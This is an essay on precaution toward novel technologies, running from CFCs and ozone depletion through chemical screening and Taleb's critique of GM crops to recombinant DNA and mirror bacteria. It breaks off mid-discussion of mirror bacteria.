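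In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the R-11 and R-12 ever made, both chlorofluorocarbons, was still in the atmosphere. They wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and wrote that the presence of the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) traces Rowland's work to Lovelock's finding. Rowland and Mario Molina asked where the gases would eventually go, and published their answer in 1974.

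CFCs hardly dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

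Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. They also release the chlorine atom, which can then react again, so it acts as a catalyst. A trace gas can thin the whole ozone layer because one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that leaves the stratosphere.

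The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. Physics Today (1995) describes the ban as precautionary, since it rested on the chemistry rather than measured ozone loss. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7 percent. Public interest faded, and the refrigeration industry kept using CFCs.

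In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply each spring. By October 1984 it was about a third below its level in the early 1970s. This figure is not directly comparable with the Academy's, which was a long-run global average, but according to the 1995 Nobel Prize press release, the Antarctic loss was far greater than anyone had expected from earlier calculations.

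The calculations had left out the clouds that form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Reactions on the surfaces of these clouds convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring. So much ClO then builds up that its molecules react with each other, which frees the chlorine without requiring free oxygen atoms. The rate of this reaction is proportional to the square of the ClO concentration, so twice as much ClO destroys ozone four times as fast. Susan Solomon and colleagues published evidence for the role of the clouds in 1986.

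Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it only halved production of the five most common CFCs, but later amendments phased them out. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the greater loss to weather and says long-term recovery is still on track.

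### Late, but perhaps not too late

Molina and Rowland's paper appeared 43 years after commercial production of chlorofluorocarbons began. Closer study in 1931 would not have helped much, and no chemist could have met a demand for a mechanism, because the necessary chemistry was not yet known. Paul Crutzen showed only in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone catalytically, and until then chemists had little reason to look for a similar cycle involving chlorine.

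A defender of the mechanism test can answer that the warning still came in time. Molina and Rowland published eleven years before Farman, and the ozone layer is recovering. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes simulations of what could have happened without the treaty, with emissions of ozone-depleting gases continuing to grow, including one in which the ozone layer might collapse in the middle of this century. On this view, the test failed for four decades, but the damage was tolerable.

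Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought only luck had kept the damage from being much worse. In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he argued that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to make the crucial measurements. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone about 60 times as effectively as chlorine. The compounds that hold chlorine in an inactive form are much less stable when they contain bromine instead, so bromine can destroy a lot of ozone even without polar clouds.

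Bromine was one of the eight elements that Midgley's team kept on their list of candidates. The team favoured chlorine and fluorine over it because they had noticed that toxicity tended to rise towards the bottom of the periodic table, a reason unrelated to ozone.

The size of the danger Crutzen describes depends on which compounds the industry would have chosen. CBr₂F₂, the bromine counterpart of R-12, lasts only a few years in the air, so far less of it would have reached the stratosphere. CBrF₃, which manufacturers sold for fire extinguishers, lasts for more than half a century. An industry that released the longer-lived kind on the scale of CFCs could have produced something like Crutzen's catastrophe. His argument does not show that this was likely, only that the mechanism test cannot ensure that scientists find an explanation before the damage occurs.

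The years after 1974 also count against the test. By 1982 the mechanism was known and had survived several years of checking, but scientists' best estimate still did not predict the ozone hole. They had correctly identified the catalyst but overlooked the conditions under which it works fastest. A regulator who took the mechanism as a complete account of the danger would have thought CFCs much safer than they were.

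### How rarely a chemical proves globally dangerous

If the mechanism test missed CFCs, a regulator might prefer to treat every new chemical as a possible CFC. But Wang and colleagues, cited in *The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability*, counted about 355,000 chemicals and mixtures registered worldwide, of which some 69,000 were in commerce.

International treaties give a rough idea of how few registered chemicals have proved dangerous on a global scale. The Montreal Protocol controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances. The Stockholm Convention, the main treaty on toxic chemicals that persist and travel long distances, has fewer than 40 entries. Together, these substances and entries make up about 1 in 2,500 registered chemicals.

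This is probably an undercount. Some entries cover whole families of compounds, and *One planet* notes that most potentially hazardous compounds in use fall under no global convention. Scientists have also looked for few chemicals in the environment. *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?* found published measurements for 5.1 percent of the chemicals on the American industrial inventory, 7.5 percent on the Chinese and 9.4 percent on the European. Before 1974, R-12 would have looked harmless in any such count.

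Raising the alarm about every chemical would be unjustified even if the treaties had missed most of the globally dangerous ones. Suppose they have missed nine out of every ten, so that the true number is 1,400. Then 99.6 percent of alarms about registered chemicals would be false. If all 1,400 were among the 69,000 in commerce, 98 percent of alarms about those would still be false. Unlike a single outcome, hundreds of thousands of outcomes are evidence about the average risk.

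The same rate is too high to ignore when new chemicals keep arriving, because the small risks add up, as with the seatbelt. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026) quotes Rachel Carson's 1962 figure of almost 500 new chemicals coming into use each year in the United States alone. At 1 in 2,500, that is about one globally dangerous chemical every five years.

Some environmental scientists have nevertheless set the limit at zero. The planetary boundaries framework tries to define how far humans can alter the Earth's major systems before those systems become unstable, and one of its boundaries covers "novel entities", chiefly synthetic chemicals and materials. Richardson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the only truly safe amount of such a substance is none, unless someone has fully assessed it. Their proposal applies the unknown-tail argument to every synthetic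 chemical that hasn't been fully assessed.

Researchers within the field objected that the proposal proves too much. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, call a zero limit "unattainable and undesirable", because societies rely on what these substances do. They want "operational precaution", which tolerates some uncertainty but tries to keep the combined pressure from chemicals below levels that could destabilise the Earth's systems. An earlier version of the boundary relied on new chemicals appearing faster than anyone can assess them. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”*, replied that this measures society's capacity to screen chemicals and does not locate a threshold in nature, though he thinks the world has probably crossed one.

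### Screening by properties

Between waiting for a mechanism and suspecting everything, a regulator can look for properties that would make an unknown harm hard to contain. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, began from three conditions that a chemical must meet together to pose an unknown threat of this kind:

1. It has a disruptive effect, so far unknown, on a vital Earth system process.
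2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem on a global scale.
3. The effect is not readily reversible.

CFCs met all three, as Scheringer and colleagues observe, but that judgement was made afterwards. Nobody can check a chemical for an effect that is by definition unknown, or predict when that effect will be discovered.

MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, therefore asked how a chemical could come to meet each condition, and turned the answers into profiles that a regulator could compare with real chemicals. Some profiles describe types of effect and others describe types of exposure. For example, a chemical that breaks down very slowly and travels easily through air or water can spread across the planet before anyone notices a problem, and will remain after emissions stop. MacLeod and colleagues found unknown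 effects hardest to screen for, and recommended relying on the exposure profiles and on monitoring the natural processes that a chemical might disturb.

This kind of screening is selective enough to be useful. Environmental chemists have since scored 8,648 industrial chemicals for persistence and for the distance they travel. About 2 percent (155) scored above the 90th percentile of a reference set of well-studied contaminants for persistence and travel in air, and about 5 percent (405) did so for water. Most of these may be harmless, but a regulator can examine a few hundred chemicals far more easily than all 8,648.

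### Whether screening would have caught CFCs

By 1973, a screen for persistence and reach would clearly have flagged R-12 as a hazard on the available evidence. The gas stays in the air for about a century, and Lovelock's measurements showed that nearly all of what had been released was still there. He concluded from the same data that it was harmless, because he was asking whether it was toxic or reactive where people would encounter it.

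The biochemist Peter Goldman had drawn that conclusion a year earlier, in a 1972 paper that Scheringer and colleagues recall. Goldman studied whether enzymes could break the bond between carbon and fluorine. He warned of "at least a potential threat to the environment" because the bond was so stable and industry was using more and more compounds that contained it, including refrigerants and aerosol propellants. He had no theory about ozone. His warning came only two years before Molina and Rowland's, but it required much less knowledge, and a chemist could have given a version of it decades earlier.

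How much earlier is less certain. Kettering had asked for a stable gas with a boiling point between 0 and −40 °C, so Midgley knew in 1930 that his product was durable and that any leaks would reach the air. But some refrigerants that are stable inside a machine react with other chemicals in the atmosphere within weeks or years. In 1930 nobody understood those reactions or could measure trace gases well enough to see whether R-12 was accumulating. A screen then could have given a reason to investigate, but it could not have settled whether R-12 would last in the atmosphere.

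It would also have left open what to do. A ban in 1931 would have kept sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride in kitchens because of a danger nobody could identify. A milder precaution was available, because a refrigerator holds its gas in a sealed circuit while an aerosol can releases all of it. A rule that allowed persistent gases only in sealed equipment, and required makers to recover them, would have prevented much of the release while keeping most of the benefit. The American ban of 1978 followed part of this logic by dealing with aerosols first.

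The screen also helps researchers find mechanisms. Molina and Rowland started with a persistent gas that was building up in the air, rather than with a theory of ozone loss. Asking where the gas would go led them to the mechanism.

### Current rules on persistent chemicals

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, screens chemicals by their properties, but its criteria would not have caught CFCs. Scheringer and colleagues explain that the criteria reflect the chemicals that prompted the treaty, such as the insecticide DDT, which build up in animals' bodies. The table compares the main criteria with what is now known about the CFC R-12.

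| Property | Stockholm criterion | R-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over 2 months in water, or 6 months in soil or sediment | Very persistent |
| Long-range travel | Half-life in air over 2 days | Stays in air for about a century |
| Accumulation in organisms | Over 100,000 times as soluble in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, as in water | About 150 times |
| Harm | Evidence of harm, or data indicating that harm is possible | None before 1974 |

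R-12 easily passes the tests in the first two rows and fails the one in the third. The fourth test requires some evidence of harm, so it brings back a weaker form of the mechanism test.

European Union rules go further by treating a chemical that is very persistent and accumulates strongly in organisms as a substance of very high concern, even if nobody has shown it to be toxic. In 2023 the Union added a hazard class for chemicals that are very persistent and very mobile, which requires neither toxicity nor accumulation in organisms. This class comes close to the profiles of MacLeod and colleagues, but mobility here means movement in water, so it was not designed for gases like R-12.

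Scheringer and colleagues recommend avoiding highly persistent chemicals wherever possible, even those that do not seem particularly toxic. Their main evidence is that harm tends to appear late. PFOA, one of the fluorinated compounds known as PFAS or "forever chemicals", had been on the market for 75 years when experts officially identified it as a human carcinogen in 2024. By the time a risk becomes visible, so many products depend on the chemical that replacing it is slow and expensive. Judging chemicals by their persistence avoids this problem because persistence can be measured before the first sale.

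Persistence is often what makes a chemical useful, so a strict rule against it would exclude many materials that people buy because they last. McLinden and Huber report that when engineers drew up requirements for new refrigerants in 1987, they put stability first, because a refrigerant's other properties do not matter if it breaks down in use. A less persistent chemical does not always solve the problem either. The newest fluorinated refrigerants break down quickly in the air, but some of them turn into trifluoroacetic acid, which is extremely persistent and falls with the rain. German authorities have proposed classifying this acid as toxic to reproduction. A screen therefore has to cover a chemical's breakdown products as well as the chemical itself.

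Persistence matters so much for chemicals because they cannot reproduce. Old equipment and products can leak them for years after production ends, but once these releases stop, the amount in the environment can only fall, and the main question is how fast. Jahnke and colleagues would exclude genetically modified organisms from the boundary for novel entities because living things can reproduce and pass on their genes.

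## Genetically modified crops and the test of uncontrolled spread

Plants can keep multiplying after people stop growing them, unlike even the most persistent chemicals. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, used this difference in a rule for deciding which technologies deserve strong precaution. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call their version of the principle "non-naive" because they intend it only for harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They conclude that it rules out genetically modified crops but allows most other innovations. If they are right, the unknown-tail argument does not prove too much.

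### Ruin and repeated exposure

Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover. Taleb and his co-authors took the idea from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler can win back a partial loss, but once he has lost all his money he has nothing left to bet. Mathematicians call such a state absorbing because a process that enters it never leaves. The extinction of a species is another absorbing state.

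A small risk of ruin becomes large if people take it often enough. If each exposure has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Taleb and colleagues give the example of a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin per exposure. After 10,000 exposures, the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue. They infer that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

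This inference assumes that the risk does not shrink. The table compares a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 with one that starts at the same level but falls by 0.1 percent after each exposure, because people learn from experience.

| Exposures | Chance of ruin, constant risk | Chance of ruin, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

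Even slow learning keeps the total risk below 10 percent, however long the exposures go on. Repetition also adds little when each exposure carries almost no risk. If a new glue had a 10^−30 chance of ending the world, 10,000 new glues would have a combined chance of 10^−26. Repetition strengthens the case against technologies that carry a small but real chance of ruin, but applying the principle still requires a way to identify them.

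### Local and systemic harm

Taleb and his co-authors sort technologies by how far the harm can reach and how fat its tail is.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

Outside the bottom right cell, they are content with cost-benefit analysis and ordinary risk management.

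They argue that an analyst can judge how far a harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be, by studying whether a disturbance in one part of the system would spread to others. This is partly true. Screening chemicals for persistence and reach could have flagged CFCs before anyone knew that they damaged ozone. But such a screen measures only how far a chemical travels, and a chemical can reach a place without doing harm there.

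Taleb and colleagues do not apply the precautionary principle to small-scale nuclear power. They accept that a reactor accident can do great damage, but argue that scientists have studied meltdowns, radiation and waste extensively, and that the damage from a limited number of reactors would stay far below global scale. They would apply the principle to nuclear power in large quantities, and they worry about waste that stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years. They consider modified crops dangerous even in small amounts, because a modified plant can cross with its wild relatives and nobody could separate the two afterwards. They also point out that almost everyone eats products made from maize. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* (Tagliabue, 2015), a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, ridicules them for treating nuclear holocaust as a local risk, but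 they were writing about power stations, not weapons.

"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) exempts vaccines on the grounds that they pose no systemic risk, and antibiotics as long as their use stays limited. The exemption for antibiotics is hard to reconcile with the paper's reasons for condemning genetically modified crops. Its appendix lists treatment-resistant bacteria among the unintended effects of antibiotics, and these bacteria multiply and pass from patient to patient. Antibiotics are therefore a clearer case of self-replicating harm than maize is. Hardly anyone thinks governments should have banned penicillin, so a capacity for self-replicating harm cannot be enough to justify a ban.

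### Roads, lake monsters and butterflies

The paper answers several versions of the charge that it proves too much. One is that nothing is totally safe, so a consistent follower of the principle would never cross a road. Taleb and his co-authors reply that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one person's fatal mistake does not cause others to make it. Road deaths are thin-tailed across the population, and no traffic accident can end the species. This reply succeeds, and the same reasoning exempts the glue and most other consumer products.

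Another version of the objection holds that nobody has disproved the Loch Ness monster, so precaution requires people to act as if it existed. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the monster matters only to someone deciding whether to swim in the lake, and that any harm would stay there. This answer relies on the monster being confined to a lake rather than on its implausibility, so it does not help against an imaginary threat with global reach. A column in The Stream applies the reasoning to an alien invasion, which would have enormous consequences but for which there is no evidence. People even face a relevant decision about whether to send radio signals into space. To dismiss the aliens, Taleb and his co-authors would need something like Read's appeal to judgement about which threats are mad, and the grid does not include such a judgement.

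The butterfly objection is that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues reply that small disturbances rarely grow in a system with as many parts as the Earth, and that nature has survived trillions of them. As with colliders, survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The reply also doesn't exempt new kinds of disturbance, which have a much shorter record. After n harmless trials, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. That limit is 3 in a trillion after a trillion trials, but still 0.3 percent after a thousand.

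For the same reason, they are not reassured that the potato came to Europe from the Americas without causing an ecological disaster. They compare this to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They are right that a few successes prove little, but nearly every invention has a short record. So most inventions escape their principle only because the harm they could do cannot spread far enough.

### The return of infinite harm

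The formal argument in *The Precautionary Principle* threatens even these exemptions. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as infinite, and then, as with Nordhaus's asteroid, no probability is too small to matter. On the project's web page they deny any connection with Pascal's wager, but this step has the same form. It also brings back the butterfly problem, since three trillionths of infinity is still infinity. They avoid this result by treating the probability of some risks as practically zero, which is sensible but requires a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

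The neurologist Steven Novella imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making a black hole that swallows the Earth (*Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, The NESS, 2014). Novella would run it. Among eight billion living people, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths. If 10^24 future people also count, the expected loss is a trillion deaths, and the experiment looks reckless unless fusion also makes other catastrophes less likely. Reasonable people can disagree about which calculation is right, but if ruin is infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite in both.

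Taleb and his co-authors assume that gains are finite, but by their measure a permanent gain, such as the eradication of a disease, is also infinite. A ban also has some chance of leading to ruin. In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, Lusk (2014) credits Stuart Hayashi with the complaint that the Taleb paper resembles an experiment without a control group. The risk of modified crops should be compared with the risk of the methods that farmers would otherwise use.

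The paper partly answers the many-gods objection by favouring precautions that remove something over those that add something, because additions have unforeseen side effects. It calls the risk of famine without modified crops a red herring, arguing that bad policy is to blame for hunger and calculating that the maize Americans turn into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. If this is right, a ban on modified crops is much less likely to cause catastrophe than the objection suggests. But giving up a tool leaves existing dangers in place. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) argues that people should learn to manipulate genes partly to prevent another Black Death.

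A government could apply the principle without relying on infinity by capping the total chance of ruin. Keeping that chance below 1 percent over 10,000 equally risky exposures would require the risk of each to be below about one in a million. This cap would forbid some technologies and allow others, but someone would have to estimate each technology's risk, which Taleb and his co-authors hoped to avoid.

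### Whether engineering makes the tail fat

Modified crops belong in the bottom right cell only if the harm they could do is fat-tailed. Taleb and colleagues give a general argument that it is. They write that when many independent local events add up, the central limit theorem guarantees a thin tail, because such sums tend towards a bell curve. The tail becomes fat when events reinforce each other, as the failures of connected banks did in 2008. They call traditional breeding "bottom-up" because a bad variety fails on a few farms and dies out. Moving a fish gene into a tomato is "top-down" because the new plant skips generations of local testing and growers may soon plant it over a large area.

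The mathematics does not establish this contrast. If individual losses have fat tails, their sum has a fat tail too, even when the losses are independent. The paper's appendix defines fat-tailed distributions by a property of independent losses, namely that when the sum of two is very large, one of them accounts for almost all of it. Dependence does not guarantee a fat tail either, since two correlated losses and their sum can all follow bell curves. Finding out which kind of tail a crop's losses have requires studying those losses, and the paper does not estimate a tail index for engineered or traditional crops.

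History also fits the contrast badly. Conjectures and Refutations notes that evolution sets no limit on harm, since the Black Death, which nobody engineered, killed 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population. Taleb and his co-authors accept that nature produces mass extinctions over millions of years, but maintain that its tails are otherwise thin at the scale of the planet. Yet they warn elsewhere in the paper that a fat tail can easily look thin for that long. Their example of the danger of monoculture, the planting of a single crop over large areas, is the nineteenth-century potato famine, and that potato came from traditional breeding.

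Tagliabue notes that breeders have used radiation and chemicals to create new varieties by random mutation. Herbicide-tolerant maize can be produced by inserting genes or by inducing mutations, yet Taleb and colleagues would condemn only the first kind. On their web page, they reply to such comparisons that they mean only transgenic organisms, which carry genes transferred from elsewhere, and that these form a distinct class of risk. But if the danger comes from skipping generations of local selection, the mutated maize has skipped them too. Their argument instead supports the reasonable rule of planting every new variety, however it was produced, on a small scale until its faults have had time to appear.

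### From a stray gene to ruin

*Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb's reply to critics, says that modified crops make a good illustration partly because "they multiply". The spread test, which asks whether the harm can multiply without human help, starts from this idea. The 2014 paper, however, also counts wide adoption as a sign of systemic risk, and reports that almost 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of soybeans were genetically modified in 2014. Those crops covered so much land because farmers kept planting them, and farmers could stop. If wide adoption counted as uncontrolled spread, the principle would also apply to a popular glue.

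Crossing with wild plants is closer to what the test requires, because it happens whether or not anyone wants it. But an escaped gene spreads through a wild population only if each plant that carries it leaves, on average, more than one carrier in the next generation. Suppose 1,000 wild plants acquire a gene. After 50 generations, there are about 5 carriers if each plant leaves an average of 0.9, and about 117,000 if each leaves 1.1. The average depends on the gene and the place. Herbicide tolerance, for example, helps a weed in a sprayed field but is of little use in a forest.

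Even a gene that spread in this way would cause ruin only if it also did grave harm to many species across most of the world before anyone could respond. In a critique, the Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, reconstructs the feared catastrophe as one in which escaped genes make a crop so desirable that the whole world plants it, and a disease then destroys it. The lab answers that no known process moves genes on that scale and that no plant species grows everywhere. Adapting a crop to a new region takes far more than a few genes, and most plant diseases need particular conditions. Farmers could use chemicals to protect the harvest until breeders developed a resistant variety.

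This is strong evidence against one scenario, but Taleb and his co-authors do not commit to that scenario, and they also fear effects on human health. More generally, Weitzman thought natural selection made it unlikely that a plant bred for farmers would outcompete wild ones. Novella adds in his post for The NESS that invasive species, which he considers far riskier than modified crops, can devastate an ecosystem without ending it, because a new equilibrium forms.

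Whether crossing could cause ruin also depends on what counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues describe ecological ruin as an irreversible end of life "at some scale", which need not be the whole planet. If losing one wild plant species counts, a stray gene might cause ruin, but so might a dam or a new road, and the principle would again forbid far too much. If only a global loss counts, nobody has described a credible way for a stray gene to cause one.

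Taleb is impatient with objections from biologists. The paper compares them to asking a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. Andrew Gelman, a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, approved of this point (Gelman 2015). It is fair when applied to the mathematics of repeated bets, but the odds at a roulette table depend on how the wheel is built, just as whether a gene can spread depends on biology. Taleb allows that a critic can rebut the principle in a particular domain by showing that the tails there are thin or that the effects are not systemic, which is what the geneticists were trying to do.

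### Evidence from farms and diets

The most thorough review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). According to Choices' *Experiences and Prospects of Genetically Engineered Crops*, the committee gathered questions from the public and assessed twenty years of literature. It examined about 900 publications, mostly on maize, soybeans and cotton. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them.

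The committee found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale posed a different risk to human health from conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. Seed World's *She's in a League of Her Own* reports the committee's finding that genes had moved from modified crops into wild relatives, but that no example showed this had harmed the environment. Insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops had not reduced the overall diversity of plants and insects on farms. The committee did find that some insects and weeds had evolved resistance to the toxins and herbicides used with these crops, a harm that spreads by itself. Resistance is a serious problem for farmers, but it is far from ruin, and conventional pesticides cause it too.

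Taleb and his co-authors cite studies that report possible harm, for example to human cells. But David Ropeik, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens*, observes that none of these studies points to harm on the scale of ruin.

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about thirty years, and nobody has documented a self-spreading catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, thirty harmless years are compatible with a yearly risk of ruin as high as 10 percent, so Taleb is right that a clean record alone cannot establish safety from ruin.

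The absence of smaller disasters is more informative. If the harm followed a power law with a tail index of 1, disasters a hundredth as bad as the worst would be a hundred times as common, so some should have appeared by now if the worst were at all likely. Their absence would not rule out a catastrophe that arrives without smaller harms first. The best evidence about that danger is what biologists know about how genes spread, which makes a global catastrophe from modified maize very unlikely. This knowledge is less reassuring about engineered microbes, which reproduce much faster and without farmers' help.

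### Taleb and his co-authors on AI

The 2014 paper does not mention AI, and the project's web page lists no work on AI, though the page does list a statement on climate models and a decision in which the Philippine Supreme Court applied the precautionary principle to transgenic crops. Taleb's remarks about AI to the financial press have been about investment. In an interview reported in Business Insider's *'Black Swan' author Nassim Taleb warned about the stock market's brewing AI bubble* (2023), he warned that AI shares were overpriced. investingLive's *Taleb spoke with Bloomberg TV ICYMI* reports that he later compared the AI boom to the dot-com era. Neither remark applies the precautionary principle to AI.

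In the chapter on climate and precaution, Read is "less bothered" than some by the prospect of AI eliminating humanity. Read thinks that genuine intelligence probably requires a body and a social life, so strong AI is a long way off, and that the high-energy society needed to build it will either scale itself back or collapse under climate change first. Read adds that an advocate of precaution should not gamble too much on this. The abstract of Read's talk *What is to be done?* repeats the doubt about superintelligence but describes AI as a likely accelerator of several global dangers, including accidental nuclear war, financial meltdown and dangerous synthetic biology.

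Read's reasons for worrying less about an AI takeover are forecasts of what is likely, but Read argues elsewhere in the same chapter that such forecasts should not be decisive when the possible harm is ruin. The grid classifies risks only by how far the harm could reach and how fat its tail is, and a machine could do systemic harm without a body or anything Read would call intelligence. If AI does make accidental nuclear war more likely, its path to ruin is clearer than any that Taleb and his co-authors identified for maize.

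## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Microbes can multiply within hours without human help, so some of them pass the spread test far more clearly than maize does. Biologists have twice asked their colleagues not to make a new kind of microbe. In 1974 they were worried about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, but experiments removed most of that worry within about six years. In 2024 they were worried about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, and the surest way to find out whether these bacteria are dangerous would be to make some.

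### The moratorium and Asilomar

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began working to put a gene from SV40, a monkey virus, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own DNA. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by June 1971 she had isolated a plasmid and shown that it could re-enter the bacterium *E. coli*. That month she took a course at Cold Spring Harbor, where her plan alarmed the instructor, Robert Pollack. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread cancer genes like an ordinary infection. Berg's laboratory postponed the experiment.

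Joining DNA soon became easy, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they lacked. The other was using bacteria to copy DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. Nobody had evidence that such bacteria had hurt anyone. Much like the unknown-tail argument, the group's case rested on ignorance, but they asked only for a delay until scientists could assess the hazards and hold an international meeting.

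In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most experiments and to match containment to the estimated risk. Swapping genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed only ordinary laboratory care. Cloning animal viruses needed more secure rooms and host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

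The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed rules in 1976. Physical containment levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where researchers followed safe practices, to P4, a sealed suite like those used for the deadliest viruses. For some of the riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive in the gut.

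### Testing the feared infection

Pollack's fear could come true only if the bacteria survived in people, the viral DNA passed from the bacteria into human cells, and the DNA worked there. Researchers could test these steps separately. Volunteers who swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, usually cleared it within days. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues copied the DNA of a plant virus in bacteria and found that the plasmid carrying it did not infect test plants (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977).

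Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test in a P4 laboratory and published it in *Science* in 1979. They chose polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice very easily but is not known to infect people. They inserted its whole genome into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*, and fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The team found no antibodies in the blood that would have indicated an infection. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA became infectious again when the team cut it out of the plasmid. The bacteria had therefore copied a working viral genome, which did not infect the mice because it could not get free of the plasmid.

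In a companion study, however, the group found that viral DNA inserted as two copies, joined end to end, could infect mice after injection, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. Light, Chowdhury and colleagues (1980), in *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment*, reported that a single cloned piece of the virus could cause tumours. Cloned viral genes can therefore be harmful, but the mouse experiments showed that *E. coli* is a very poor way of delivering them, and Pollack's epidemic depended on that delivery.

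In 1977 a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had also concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978, and in 1980 it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

### Reversed molecules

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness. Left alone with suitable food, it would live as its natural counterpart does. But living things recognise, digest and attack each other with molecules that have to fit together, and a natural enzyme generally doesn't fit a mirror protein.

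Biologists first saw this isolation as a safety feature, much as chemists had mistaken the inertness of CFCs for a guarantee of safety. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church imagined in their book *Regenesis* a separate industrial biology that could neither infect natural life nor catch anything from it. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who concluded in *Science* that this isolation was a danger. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that an organism natural life cannot attack might spread through much of the living world. Most of them had doubted this at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

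Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. They would need no special adaptation to any one host, so the same strain might infect people, animals and plants. Outside the body they would be immune to the viruses that kill natural bacteria, and probably to many of the microbes that eat them. Animals would carry them to new places, where they would evolve and diversify.

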